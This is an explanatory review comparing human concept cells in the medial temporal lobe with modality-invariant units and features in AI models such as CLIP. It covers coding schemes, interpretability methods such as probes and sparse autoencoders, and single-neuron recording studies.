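# Modality-invariant concepts in neural networks and human concept cells

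## What does it mean to represent a concept regardless of modality?

A modality is a form in which content arrives, such as a picture, a written word, speech or a smell. A modality-invariant representation is activity in a brain or an artificial neural network that stands for the same concept whatever the modality of the input. Neuroscientists have reported such activity in single human neurons since 2005, and AI researchers have reported something like it in single units of artificial networks since 2021. If an AI model represents a concept in one place for every modality, anyone who wants to study or change how the model uses that concept has one place to look.

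One neuron of this kind was in the left hippocampus of a patient with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to prepare for possible surgery. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) showed patients three pictures of a person and the person's written name, and played the name in a synthesized voice. They presented each of these five stimuli thirty times. When the person was the actor Jackie Chan, the neuron's firing rate rose from 3.65 spikes (electrical pulses) a second at rest to an average of 14.19 across the five stimuli. The neuron did not respond to another actor, Luciano Castro.

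The medial temporal lobe (MTL) includes the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal region, and people need it to form new memories of events. A concept cell is an MTL neuron that fires selectively in response to one or a few concepts, across different pictures of them and often their names. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, which requires a unit to respond to exactly one of the pictures shown and also to the matching written name. Of their 314 selective units, 86 met this definition.

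The best-known artificial counterpart is a unit in CLIP, an image-recognition model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that the unit responds to a picture of a spider, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man in costume or drawn, and to a picture of the word "spider". Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found the unit, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* lists it as neuron 244 in the second-to-last layer of one version of CLIP. It is less like the Jackie Chan neuron than it first appears, for two reasons. The word reaches the unit as pixels, through the same image-processing network as the photograph, whereas the patient heard Chan's name spoken. It also isn't obvious which concept the unit stands for, since spiders and Spider-Man are different things.

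### Units, directions and codes

The state of a network layer at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit. A brain recording gives a similar list, with the number of spikes each neuron fired in a short window. A "unit" in such a recording is sometimes a few neighbouring neurons whose spikes the electrode cannot separate. In a model, a neuron is one hidden unit. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, "neuron" usually means a unit inside an MLP block, one of the two kinds of processing step that the network repeats.

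A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units. If a layer of three units has activity (2, 0, 5) and a direction has weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), the activity along that direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. If the direction stands for "spider", 5.2 measures how strongly "spider" is present. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, call a direction or unit a feature when they treat it as standing for one concept.

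A model can encode a concept without having a single unit dedicated to it. OpenAI researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They guessed that the information was encoded along a direction in activation space, or in some more complicated shape.

The coding question is how concepts map onto units, and it has three standard answers. In a local code, each concept has its own unit. In a sparse code, each concept activates a small share of the units, and each unit may serve several concepts. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity across many units represents each concept, and no single unit identifies it. The table shows how six units represent four concepts under each code, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one.

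| Concept | Local code | Sparse code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 |
| horse | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| tower | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 |
| opera house | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 |

Suppose an experimenter can see only the first unit, and it is active. Under the local code, the concept is "spider". Under the sparse code, it could be either "spider" or "horse", and seeing one more unit would show which. Under the distributed code, three of the four concepts remain possible.

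Local codes are easy to read, but they hold fewer concepts. Six units can represent six concepts in a local code, 15 in a sparse code that uses two units for each, and up to 64 if any pattern of activity can represent a concept. A local code is also fragile. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* retells a story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin used to make fun of local codes in a 1969 lecture, in which a surgeon deletes the one cell that codes for a patient's mother and the patient loses all memory of her. Neuroscientists still call the imagined neuron a grandmother cell.

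Distributed codes can become ambiguous when two things are present at once. If their active units simply add up, "spider" with "tower" activates all six units in the table's distributed code, and so does "horse" with "tower", so the two scenes can't be told apart. The sparse code gives 1 1 0 1 1 0 for "spider" with "tower", which no other pair in the table produces. According to Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, dense codes, in which a large share of the units is active, can hold only one item at a time, while sparse codes can hold several and local codes an unlimited number. In the same comparison, sparse codes learn fast, generalize well and tolerate damage, which is why many neuroscientists regard them as a good compromise.

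These labels depend on what counts as a concept, though. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the AI company Anthropic's site for interpretability research, uses an example that Thorpe devised in 1989, in which neurons represent shapes of different colours. If one neuron responds to anything green and another to anything square, "green" has a local code, but a green square takes two neurons, and neither identifies it alone. Thorpe called this arrangement semi-local. According to the note, others might call it sparse, and machine-learning researchers often call it distributed. So a claim that a concept has "its own neuron" means little without a list of the other stimuli that the experimenters tested. Selectivity, the usual measure, is how few of the tested stimuli a neuron or feature responds to, so its reliability depends on that list.

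### How a model takes in pictures and words

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Both encoders produce embeddings of the same length, so a picture can be compared with a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. The training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns which text belongs to which image. At each step, it receives N images and their N texts and computes the cosine similarity of all N × N pairings (1 if two embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N matching pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. N was 32,768, so each step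 involved more than a billion pairings.

A detail of the objective matters for what follows. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ for a scaling constant called the temperature. The loss for image $i$, which training tries to make small, is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

and there is a mirror-image term for each text. Adding the same amount to every similarity changes nothing, because it cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction. At a given temperature, a true pair at 0.3 among false pairs at 0.1 scores exactly as well as a true pair at 0.9 among false pairs at 0.7. The objective therefore rewards a picture of a spider for being nearer to the word "spider" than to other words. It does not require the two to land on the same spot.

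Chat models that accept pictures usually start from a language model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a small network, the adapter, converts each one into the kind of vector the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the converted vectors, or visual tokens, in one sequence with the words of the prompt. To train such models in *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) keep the encoder and the language model fixed, feed in images with captions, and adjust only the adapter until the language model predicts the captions well.

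In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the encoder cuts an 896 by 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches, averages neighbouring patches until 256 vectors remain, and passes these through a single linear map into the language model, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Other designs connect the encoder to the language model in more complex ways. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that project the image vectors in this way from models that use learned queries to extract a compressed summary of the image, and from models that let image and text interact at many layers of the language model.

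Unlike CLIP's training objective, caption prediction rewards image vectors that lead the language model to the right words, whether or not those vectors resemble the ones the words themselves produce. Researchers have to measure whether the two kinds of vectors become similar anyway.

### Reading and changing activity

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to tell from a model's activity whether a concept is present. An accurate probe shows that the activity contains this information, but the model may not use it. A probe also detects only the concepts that the researcher chose to train it on.

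Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round that last limitation. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Part of the motivation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

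Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activity, a list of $n$ numbers, and $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is the SAE's description of it, a list of $m$ feature strengths, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. The SAE multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, then adds up the results and a constant to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, all taken as positive, multiplied by $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

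In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this objective on a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Newer SAEs often replace this form of the second term because it also suppresses weak features, as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) notes. One alternative keeps only the k strongest features for each input. Another penalizes the number of active features, regardless of their strength. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the second approach on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, targeting an average of 80 or 160 active features from dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000.

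That is a very sparse code, but the training required sparsity, so it is weak evidence about how the model itself encodes information. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activity or removing one. To remove a feature, Bricken et al. subtract its direction, multiplied by its current strength, and then let the model continue running. He et al. instead added selected features to push Qwen3 models toward refusing requests.

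### Four tests of invariance

"Invariant" has meant different things to different researchers, and sometimes rather little. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, the first report of concept cells, used it for a unit that responds "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely" to different pictures of one individual or object. Rey and colleagues point out that a neuron can keep its preference across many stimuli and still respond differently to each. Four tests, each asking for more than the one before in at least one respect, keep the claims apart:

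1. The unit responds to the concept in both modalities.
2. The responses in the two modalities cannot be told apart.
3. Both modalities use the same direction.
4. Changing the representation changes behaviour in both modalities.

A neuron can pass test 1 but fail test 2. In the half-second after a stimulus, an invented neuron normally fires 2 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An experimenter counts anything above 7 spikes, the baseline mean plus five standard deviations, as a response. A woman's photograph elicits 14 spikes on average and her spoken name 9, each with a standard deviation of 2, while other people's photographs and names leave the neuron at 2. Both averages exceed the threshold, so the neuron passes test 1. But someone who saw only the spike count could guess which of the two stimuli was presented by choosing "photograph" above 11.5 and "name" below. If the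 counts are normally distributed, the guess would be right about 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The neuron therefore fails test 2, because its spike count carries information about the modality as well as the person.

This failure need not affect the rest of the brain. A downstream neuron that fires when the count exceeds 5 would respond to nearly every photograph and about 98% of the spoken names, so its output would be almost independent of modality.

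A pass on test 2 is reliable only if each stimulus was presented enough times. If the two averages differed by 1.5 spikes instead of 5, the difference after six presentations of each stimulus would be 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. After thirty presentations, it would be 2.9 standard errors. Rey and colleagues chose thirty because their earlier studies, which used six, had too few for this comparison.

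Test 3 applies to the whole layer rather than a single unit. Suppose a picture of a spider raises unit A by 4 and unit B by 1, while the word "spider" raises A by 1 and B by 4. Both units respond in both modalities, but the picture's and word's vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.47. A safety monitor that measured activity along the picture's direction would register the word at less than half the strength of the picture, and might miss it. But test 3 allows differences in strength that test 2 would catch. A word that raised A by 2 and B by 0.5 would pass test 3, because its vector points the same way as the picture's at half the length. Researchers can run the test by training a probe on pictures and trying it on text, or by comparing vectors directly. Krojer and colleagues, for example, measure the cosine similarity between visual tokens inside a language model and the vectors that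 the same model produces for words in sentences.

Test 4 is whether the model uses the shared direction. A researcher finds the "spider" direction from pictures, removes it, and then tests the model on spiders in a photograph and in a written question. If the model no longer recognizes spiders in photographs but still answers the written question, it has another way to access the concept from text. The researcher should also check that answers to questions about horses stay the same, because a clumsy intervention that damages the model in general would also change its behaviour in both modalities. Recording from patients cannot provide this kind of evidence for concept cells, because it does not change the neuron's activity.

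## What have recordings from single neurons in people found?

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons can sometimes help by removing the tissue where the seizures start. If scans and scalp recordings don't show where that is, the surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain and monitor the patient for a few days to a couple of weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers record from single neurons during this time. Each electrode is a thin, hollow, flexible probe. Eight recording wires, each 40 micrometres wide, run through it and stick out 3 to 5 millimetres beyond the tip, where they pick up the spikes of nearby neurons. The surgeons choose the sites on medical grounds alone, and they often choose the MTL because some forms of epilepsy involve it.

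One wire usually picks up several neurons at once. To separate them, researchers filter the signal, mark every spike that stands out from the background noise, and group the spikes by shape. This process, called spike sorting, is important for studying concept cells because many of them rarely fire. In one 16-minute recording from a single wire in the left hippocampus, Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes and sorted them into five groups. A group with 4% of the spikes responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin. Another, with only 1%, responded to the Taj Mahal, and that response didn't show up in the unsorted recording. When researchers can't separate the spikes of several neurons, they keep them together as a multi-unit, so a multi-unit that responds to two people may be two neurons that each respond to one person.

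The researchers also have to find something that makes a neuron fire. In a screening session of about half an hour, they show the patient around 100 pictures in shuffled order, six times each, for one second at a time. After each picture, the patient presses a key to report whether it contained a person, which keeps their attention on the screen. The pictures show celebrities, landmarks and animals, and also the patient's relatives and friends, because MTL neurons respond more readily to things that matter to the patient. The researchers identify the pictures that elicited responses and return within hours with new stimuli based on them.

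This procedure limits what anyone can conclude. A neuron that did not respond to any of the 100 pictures might have responded to another one. And because the screening uses pictures, researchers would need luck to find a neuron that responds only to names.

Researchers must also choose what counts as a response. Quian Quiroga and colleagues required the spike count between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared to be at least two and to exceed the baseline mean by five standard deviations. For a very quiet neuron, the two-spike minimum is the stricter condition. Their best-known unit averaged 0.02 spikes in the baseline window, which put the five-standard-deviation threshold at 0.82, so a single spike would have exceeded it.

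### Pictures, written names and spoken names

That 2005 study recorded 993 units, 650 of them multi-units, over 21 sessions with eight patients. Of the units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures. The researchers then showed three to eight views of each person or thing that had drawn a response in the screening, varying the clothing, size and angle as much as they could.

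The best-known unit was in the left posterior hippocampus. It fired to all seven pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly at all to the other 80 pictures in the session. Those 80 included pictures of her with Brad Pitt, which a unit representing Aniston would be expected to respond to.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested whether a unit was invariant by measuring how well its spike count separated pictures of one person or thing from all the other pictures. They gradually lowered a threshold on the spike count and plotted the share of those pictures above it against the share of other pictures above it. The area under this curve is 1 if some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and about 0.5 if the spike count doesn't help to separate them. A unit passed if its area was larger than those for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 units passed,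 with a median area of 0.94. Of these, 38 preferred a person, six a landmark, five an animal and two a food. Passing doesn't require equal responses, so this measure doesn't help with test 2.

In 18 of the 21 sessions, the patients also saw names as text. Eight of the 132 units responded to a person or object and to the matching name, but to no other name. One of these responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. Another unit responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and pictures of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the unit's activity matched what the patient thought the pictures showed.

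*Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), by Quian Quiroga's group, tested names spoken by a computer voice as well as pictures and written names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes two of its cases. A neuron in the left anterior hippocampus responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actor Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in the entorhinal cortex responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but not to anyone else shown.

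The 2009 study also found that multimodal invariance increases along the MTL's hierarchy, which runs from the parahippocampal cortex, close to the visual areas, up to the hippocampus. *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* (Mackay, Reber and colleagues, 2024) reports that 72% of the visually selective neurons in the 2009 study's amygdala, hippocampus and entorhinal cortex recordings were invariant across pictures, while the parahippocampal cortex had no invariance to written or spoken names. More recent recordings by Niediek and colleagues support the low position of the parahippocampal cortex. There, 12% of selective units (15 of 123) also responded to the matching written name, compared with 32% in the hippocampus (31 of 98) and 43% in the amygdala (40 of 93).

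The order above that level is less clear. In the 2020 study with the Jackie Chan neuron, Rey and colleagues found that neurons that responded to pictures, written names and spoken names were more common in the hippocampus than in the amygdala. Niediek and colleagues did not test spoken names, which may partly explain the difference.

### How alike are the responses?

Unlike in the first two studies, Rey and colleagues presented each stimulus often enough for test 2 in the 2020 study. They recorded 450 units from the hippocampus and amygdala of six patients in 16 sessions, and 35 units responded. Seven of these responded to more than one person or thing, so there were 47 "response-eliciting identities" in all. Every patient in this field has epilepsy, but none of the responses came from tissue that the neurologists later judged to be part of the seizure zone, so epilepsy is a less likely explanation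 for them.

For 36 of the 47 identities (77%), the unit responded more to the three pictures of that identity than to randomly chosen pictures of others. If a unit responded to one picture of an identity, it responded to another with a probability of 0.78. This probability was still 0.75 when the researchers left out the picture from the screening, so the result isn't an artefact of choosing pictures that had already elicited a response.

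Responses to names were much less common, with only 38% of the identities getting a response to the written name and 45% to the spoken name. For 28%, the unit was invariant across pictures and also responded to both kinds of name. So units failed test 1, which requires only a response in both modalities, more often than they passed it, even though the researchers started from neurons they knew responded to a picture of the person.

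For test 2, Rey and colleagues tested whether a unit's responses to two stimuli for the same identity differed in strength or latency (the time before the response starts). They compared the observed difference with 1,000 differences obtained by shuffling the trial labels. If shuffling often produced a difference as large as the real one, the two responses counted as indistinguishable. The table gives the share of pairs with a significant difference, using only pairs in which both stimuli elicited a response.

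| Pair of stimuli | Different strength | Different latency |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| Picture and written name | 35% | 44% |
| Picture and spoken name | 37% | 55% |

Within vision, most pairs pass something like test 2. Across modalities, nearly two thirds of pairs pass on response strength, but only about half pass on latency. The latency result for spoken names is partly unavoidable, because a picture appears all at once and a name takes time to say. Written names also appear all at once, yet their latency still differed from that of pictures in 44% of pairs. Rey and colleagues attribute the differences to the very different inputs that the MTL receives from the cortex. The table also shows fewer differences between pictures and names than the full data do. When the researchers included stimuli that had failed the response criterion, the share of picture and written-name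 pairs with different strengths rose from 35% to 57%.

The response criterion could have produced some of this pattern, because the researchers lowered the threshold from five standard deviations to four for identities that had already passed. That added 25 responses to the original 134. As a check that doesn't depend on any threshold, they trained a decoder, a program that guesses the stimulus from the spike count on a single trial, to tell apart pictures of the same identity. For three pictures of the Argentine celebrity Charlotte Caniggia, it was right 30% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It beat chance in only 7 of the 35 units. A decoder that only had to separate responsive from non-responsive identities succeeded in 33 of the 35. These neurons therefore respond to pictures in a nearly all-or-none way, with a response to a particular person and almost no one else.

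A name also activates a somewhat different set of neurons from a picture. Rey and colleagues roughly estimate from their results that about 80% of the MTL neurons that respond to one picture of a person respond to another picture of the same person, but only about 40% respond to the person's name. Test 3 compares whole patterns of activity. If the two sets of neurons are the same size and each neuron is either on or off, the patterns for a picture and a name have a cosine similarity of 0.4, compared with 0.8 for two pictures. That is far above the overlap for two unrelated people, which the researchers put at less than 1%, but the picture and the name don't share a single direction.

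### Smells and pronouns

*Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (Kehl, Mackay and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct version of test 3, using smell. The researchers recorded 2,416 units in 17 patients who smelled 15 odours and, in most sessions, also looked at pictures of the matching objects, such as an orange for the scent of orange. They trained a decoder to identify odours from neural activity and tested it on pictures, and also did the reverse. The decoder performed above chance in both directions in the amygdala, but in only one direction in the piriform cortex, a smell-processing region outside the MTL. In the hippocampus, it did not perform significantly above chance in either direction.

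One amygdala neuron increased its firing to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word. A neuron in the piriform cortex responded to liquorice in all three forms, and also to the smell of anise, an ingredient in liquorice sweets. But neurons like these were unusual. Of the 1,856 neurons that Kehl and colleagues tested with both smells and pictures, 321 distinguished between smells, 185 distinguished between pictures, and 66 did both, compared with the 32 expected if the two properties were unrelated. The researchers used a fixed set of odours instead of searching for the one that each neuron responded to most strongly, so they probably missed some concept cells.

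Patients had to pick the name of each odour from four options, and they were wrong about a quarter of the time. Activity in the hippocampus, which failed the decoding test, predicted the name the patient chose better than it predicted the actual odour. This resembles the behaviour of the Sydney Opera House unit. Activity in the piriform cortex predicted the actual odour better than the chosen name.

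Pronouns are a harder case than names, since "he" can refer to anyone male. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, reports that cells selective for a noun became active again when patients read a pronoun referring to that noun. ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains study finds* describes a neuron that preferred the film character Shrek. In a passage about Shrek and the singer Courtney Love, the neuron fired at Shrek's name, and its activity gradually faded. It fired again at a later "he", but not at "she". When the first sentence didn't mention Shrek, the neuron didn't respond to "he". The written word alone can't explain this, so the reader's brain must already have worked out whom the pronoun refers to.

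### Neurons that respond to more than one concept

*Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried, 2015) mentions earlier cases of MTL neurons that responded to two co-stars of the same television series. The best-known pair is Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, from *Friends*. They have different names and faces, but viewers of the series have seen them together many times. This suggests that the patient's experience determines what such a neuron responds to, and Ison and colleagues tested this idea by creating new pairs.

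Researchers chose a picture of a person and a picture of a place, only one of which a neuron responded to. They then edited the person into the place and had the patient learn the pairs. One hippocampal neuron initially fired 13.1 spikes a second in response to a member of the patient's family and 3.6 in response to the Eiffel Tower, which was no more than its baseline. The patient learned the pair after seeing the combined picture once. From then on, the neuron fired an average of 7.6 spikes a second when the Eiffel Tower was shown alone. Its average response to the other landmarks fell slightly, so a general effect of familiarity does not explain the increase.

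Of 613 units, 51 responded to a picture before learning, and 21 of those 51 (41%) began to respond to its partner. Among the 562 units that had not responded to any picture, no more began to respond than would be expected by chance. Learning seems to have extended the responses of neurons that already had a preference, and to have recruited few new neurons, if any.

The experiment lasted half an hour, so it can't show whether such links persist. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) looked for lasting links in 49 patients who had not been asked to learn anything. For 261 units that responded to more than one picture, they measured how closely related the pictured things were by counting the web pages that mentioned both. Pictures that shared a neuron were more closely related than other pairs. In a smaller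 group, the patients' own ratings gave the same result for single neurons. Three measures of visual similarity did not account for the effect. However, researchers still dispute how far MTL neurons respond to shared facial features, which Cao (2025) contrasts with highly selective coding.

Even closely related concepts share few neurons. A neuron that responded to one concept had about a 4% chance of also responding to a closely related one, compared with about 1% for a weakly related one. The overlap also doesn't follow obvious categories. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a cell that responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky.

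De Falco and colleagues use response times to argue that such a neuron represents both people, rather than representing one and firing to the other's picture only because it brings the first to mind. In an earlier study, neurons that fired because a cue had made the patient recall an image took an average of 409 milliseconds to respond. The neurons that responded to several pictures in De Falco's data took 253. Their latencies for different pictures also differed by only 78 milliseconds on average, which leaves little time for one picture to prompt the memory of another. The evidence from newly learned pairs is more mixed. According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, the latencies to the old and new pictures were indistinguishable in about half of the cases.

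This makes it hard to read a concept from a single cell. *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, a 2018 study from the same research group, found that most neurons with several preferred stimuli responded to them in the same way. When Rey and colleagues compared those data with their own in 2020, the strength of the response differed in 14% of picture pairs showing different identities and 20% of pairs showing the same identity, which was not a significant difference. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the strength of an Aniston and Kudrow neuron's response which of them is on the screen. Latency helps a little more, since it differed in 19% of the pairs with different identities and 9% of those with the same one. Otherwise the experimenter needs neurons that respond to Aniston but not to Kudrow.

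### Tasks, stories and sleep

A concept cell can also fire while the patient is looking at something unrelated. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, asked twelve patients to compare two pictures shown in a row, for example by saying which object was bigger. Of 2,512 neurons, 61 preferred one of four pictures and also responded more strongly to questions containing its name. One of these neurons preferred a tie. When the patient had to compare the tie with a strawberry shown after it, the neuron fired again while the patient looked at the strawberry.

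Thirty-three of the 61 neurons behaved like this. The second burst came about 400 milliseconds later than the response to the preferred picture. It disappeared when the patients saw the same kinds of sequence but only had to count red crosses between the pictures. Across all 61 concept neurons, it was also weak or absent when patients had to judge which picture was brighter, which they can do without thinking about what the pictures show. The simplest explanation is that the neuron fires when the patient thinks about ties, whatever is on the screen.

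If that is right, changing the circumstances in which the patient thinks of someone should make little difference. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* by having nine patients learn four short stories per session, usually two about each of two people. In one story, the patient visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan, who compliments the patient's colourful shirt. The other story about Chan has a different time, place and ending.

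Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one person (or, in five cases, place) than to the other. Only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories about its preferred identity. That one may be a false positive, because at the threshold of p < 0.01 there is a 28% chance of at least one among 33 neurons. A decoder that used all the neurons in a session identified the person or place correctly 84% of the time on average, and the story 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers could track 22 of the 33 neurons when the patients later told the stories from memory. Of these 22, 16 still distinguished the identities, and none distinguished the stories.

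A lack of significant differences is weak evidence on its own, so Rey and colleagues also tested whether pairs of responses were close enough to count as equivalent. At least 95% of the comparisons passed. This is surprising because neurons in the hippocampus of rats and monkeys usually change their responses when the environment or task changes. It also conflicts with *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (Kolibius, Roux and colleagues, 2023), which reported that some human hippocampal neurons code particular episodes. Rey's stories shared a simple structure, and the patients went through them 10 to 15 times, so the stories may be a poor substitute for events that happen once.

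The neurons were active during recall, with no picture of the person on the screen. Niediek and colleagues also found this in the hippocampus and amygdala, where concept cells fired more in the five seconds before the patient saw the picture they were trying to recall. Their patients learned a story of 6 to 12 pictured items in the evening, and the researchers tracked 1,415 units through the night. During slow-wave sleep, a deep stage that many researchers link to storing memories, hippocampal concept cells for items in the same story tended to fire together. The correlation between their spike counts was 0.039, compared with 0.018 for pairs of unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates. During ripples, which are brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity in the hippocampus, these correlations rose to 0.182 and 0.040.

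These averages come from only 13 or 14 pairs of concept cells, so their size is uncertain. The order of firing did not match the order of the story. In the hippocampus during slow-wave sleep, 11 of 28 pairs of selective neurons with a clear firing order fired in story order, where chance would give 14. This is another difference from rats, whose neurons that represent places along a path fire in the same order again during sleep. Niediek and colleagues suggest that a rat's brain can assign a ready-made sequence of these neurons to new places, while a human concept cell is already tied to its concept before the story begins. The neurons they recorded responded to the preferred pictures and names before the patients had seen any of the story, and many kept the same preferences for at least 24 hours.

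Neurons can form new preferences quickly, though. Some neurons in the 2009 study responded to the researchers. The patients had met them only a day or two earlier, according to National Geographic's *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues*.

### What the delay suggests

A concept cell typically starts to fire 250 to 400 milliseconds after a picture appears. Niediek and colleagues argue that the patient has consciously recognized the person or object by then. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also think the responses come too late for visual perception, and they connect them with memory.

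The delay alone can't establish this, because a late signal might still contribute to something else, such as finding the person's name. Evidence from brain damage makes the memory interpretation more convincing. In the 1950s, surgeons removed much of the MTL on both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. He lost the ability to form new memories of events, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that he performed about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. People can evidently recognize a familiar object without concept cells.

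There is also some evidence that the strength of the response affects what a patient remembers. Mackay and colleagues had 13 patients memorize where pictures appeared in a three-by-three grid, and adjusted the difficulty so that the patients remembered about half of the positions. Neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala and entorhinal cortex that preferred a picture fired more when the patient later remembered its position. In the hippocampus, the difference appeared between 531 and 796 milliseconds after the picture, later than the initial peak of the response. But the patients may simply have been paying more attention on the trials they later remembered, which could have raised both the firing and the chance of remembering.

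Mackay's and Niediek's groups both suggest that concept cells work as pointers. On this account, other parts of the cortex store the detailed knowledge of what Jackie Chan looks and sounds like, and the MTL neurons connect to it. When a patient meets Chan at a waterfall, the pointers to Chan and the waterfall become active together, and the brain can link them by strengthening a few connections. A patient who lost the pointer to Chan should still recognize him in a film, but might not remember meeting him.

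## Do concept cells form a sparse code or belong to a distributed one?

The best available estimate is that between 0.2% and 1% of MTL neurons respond to any given concept and that a typical neuron responds to dozens of concepts, which would make the code sparse rather than local. A neuron that fires only to Jackie Chan's pictures and name in an experiment could also respond to some of the thousands of other people and things that the patient knows but the researchers did not show. The estimate dates from 2006 and rests on some strong assumptions, and newer recordings suggest that MTL neurons may carry other information in a more distributed way.

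### Gnostic units, grandmother cells and cardinal cells

Neuroscientists discussed concept cells decades before anyone recorded from one. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly specific shapes. In a 1967 book, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski argued that if this progression continued, it should end in single neurons that each respond to a particular face, hand or small object. He called them gnostic units. He expected units of the same kind to lie close together, so that damage to one area would, for example, leave a person unable to recognize faces.

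Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, recounts that he and his colleagues, who knew Konorski's work, later found neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys that fire selectively to faces or hands. These neurons only partly match the prediction. Even the most selective face cells usually respond to several other faces, though less strongly, so a group of cells probably represents a particular face.

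Jerome Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" without knowing about Konorski. His own version of the story, in a 1995 letter that Gross reprints in shortened form, differs from the one Quanta Magazine retells. In the letter, a surgeon finds and destroys some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but doesn't know who cooked the blintzes he loved as a child. So even this caricature of a local code had thousands of neurons for one concept. A local code is fragile only if each concept has a single cell, and hardly anyone has proposed that.

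In 1972, Horace Barlow suggested that one cell could not represent all the aspects of a percept, but a small number of cells could. Neuroscientists would now call this a sparse code. Barlow called the cells cardinals, in reference to the single "pontifical" cell to which William James had written in 1890 that all of consciousness is attached, because cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous.

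### What would count as a grandmother cell?

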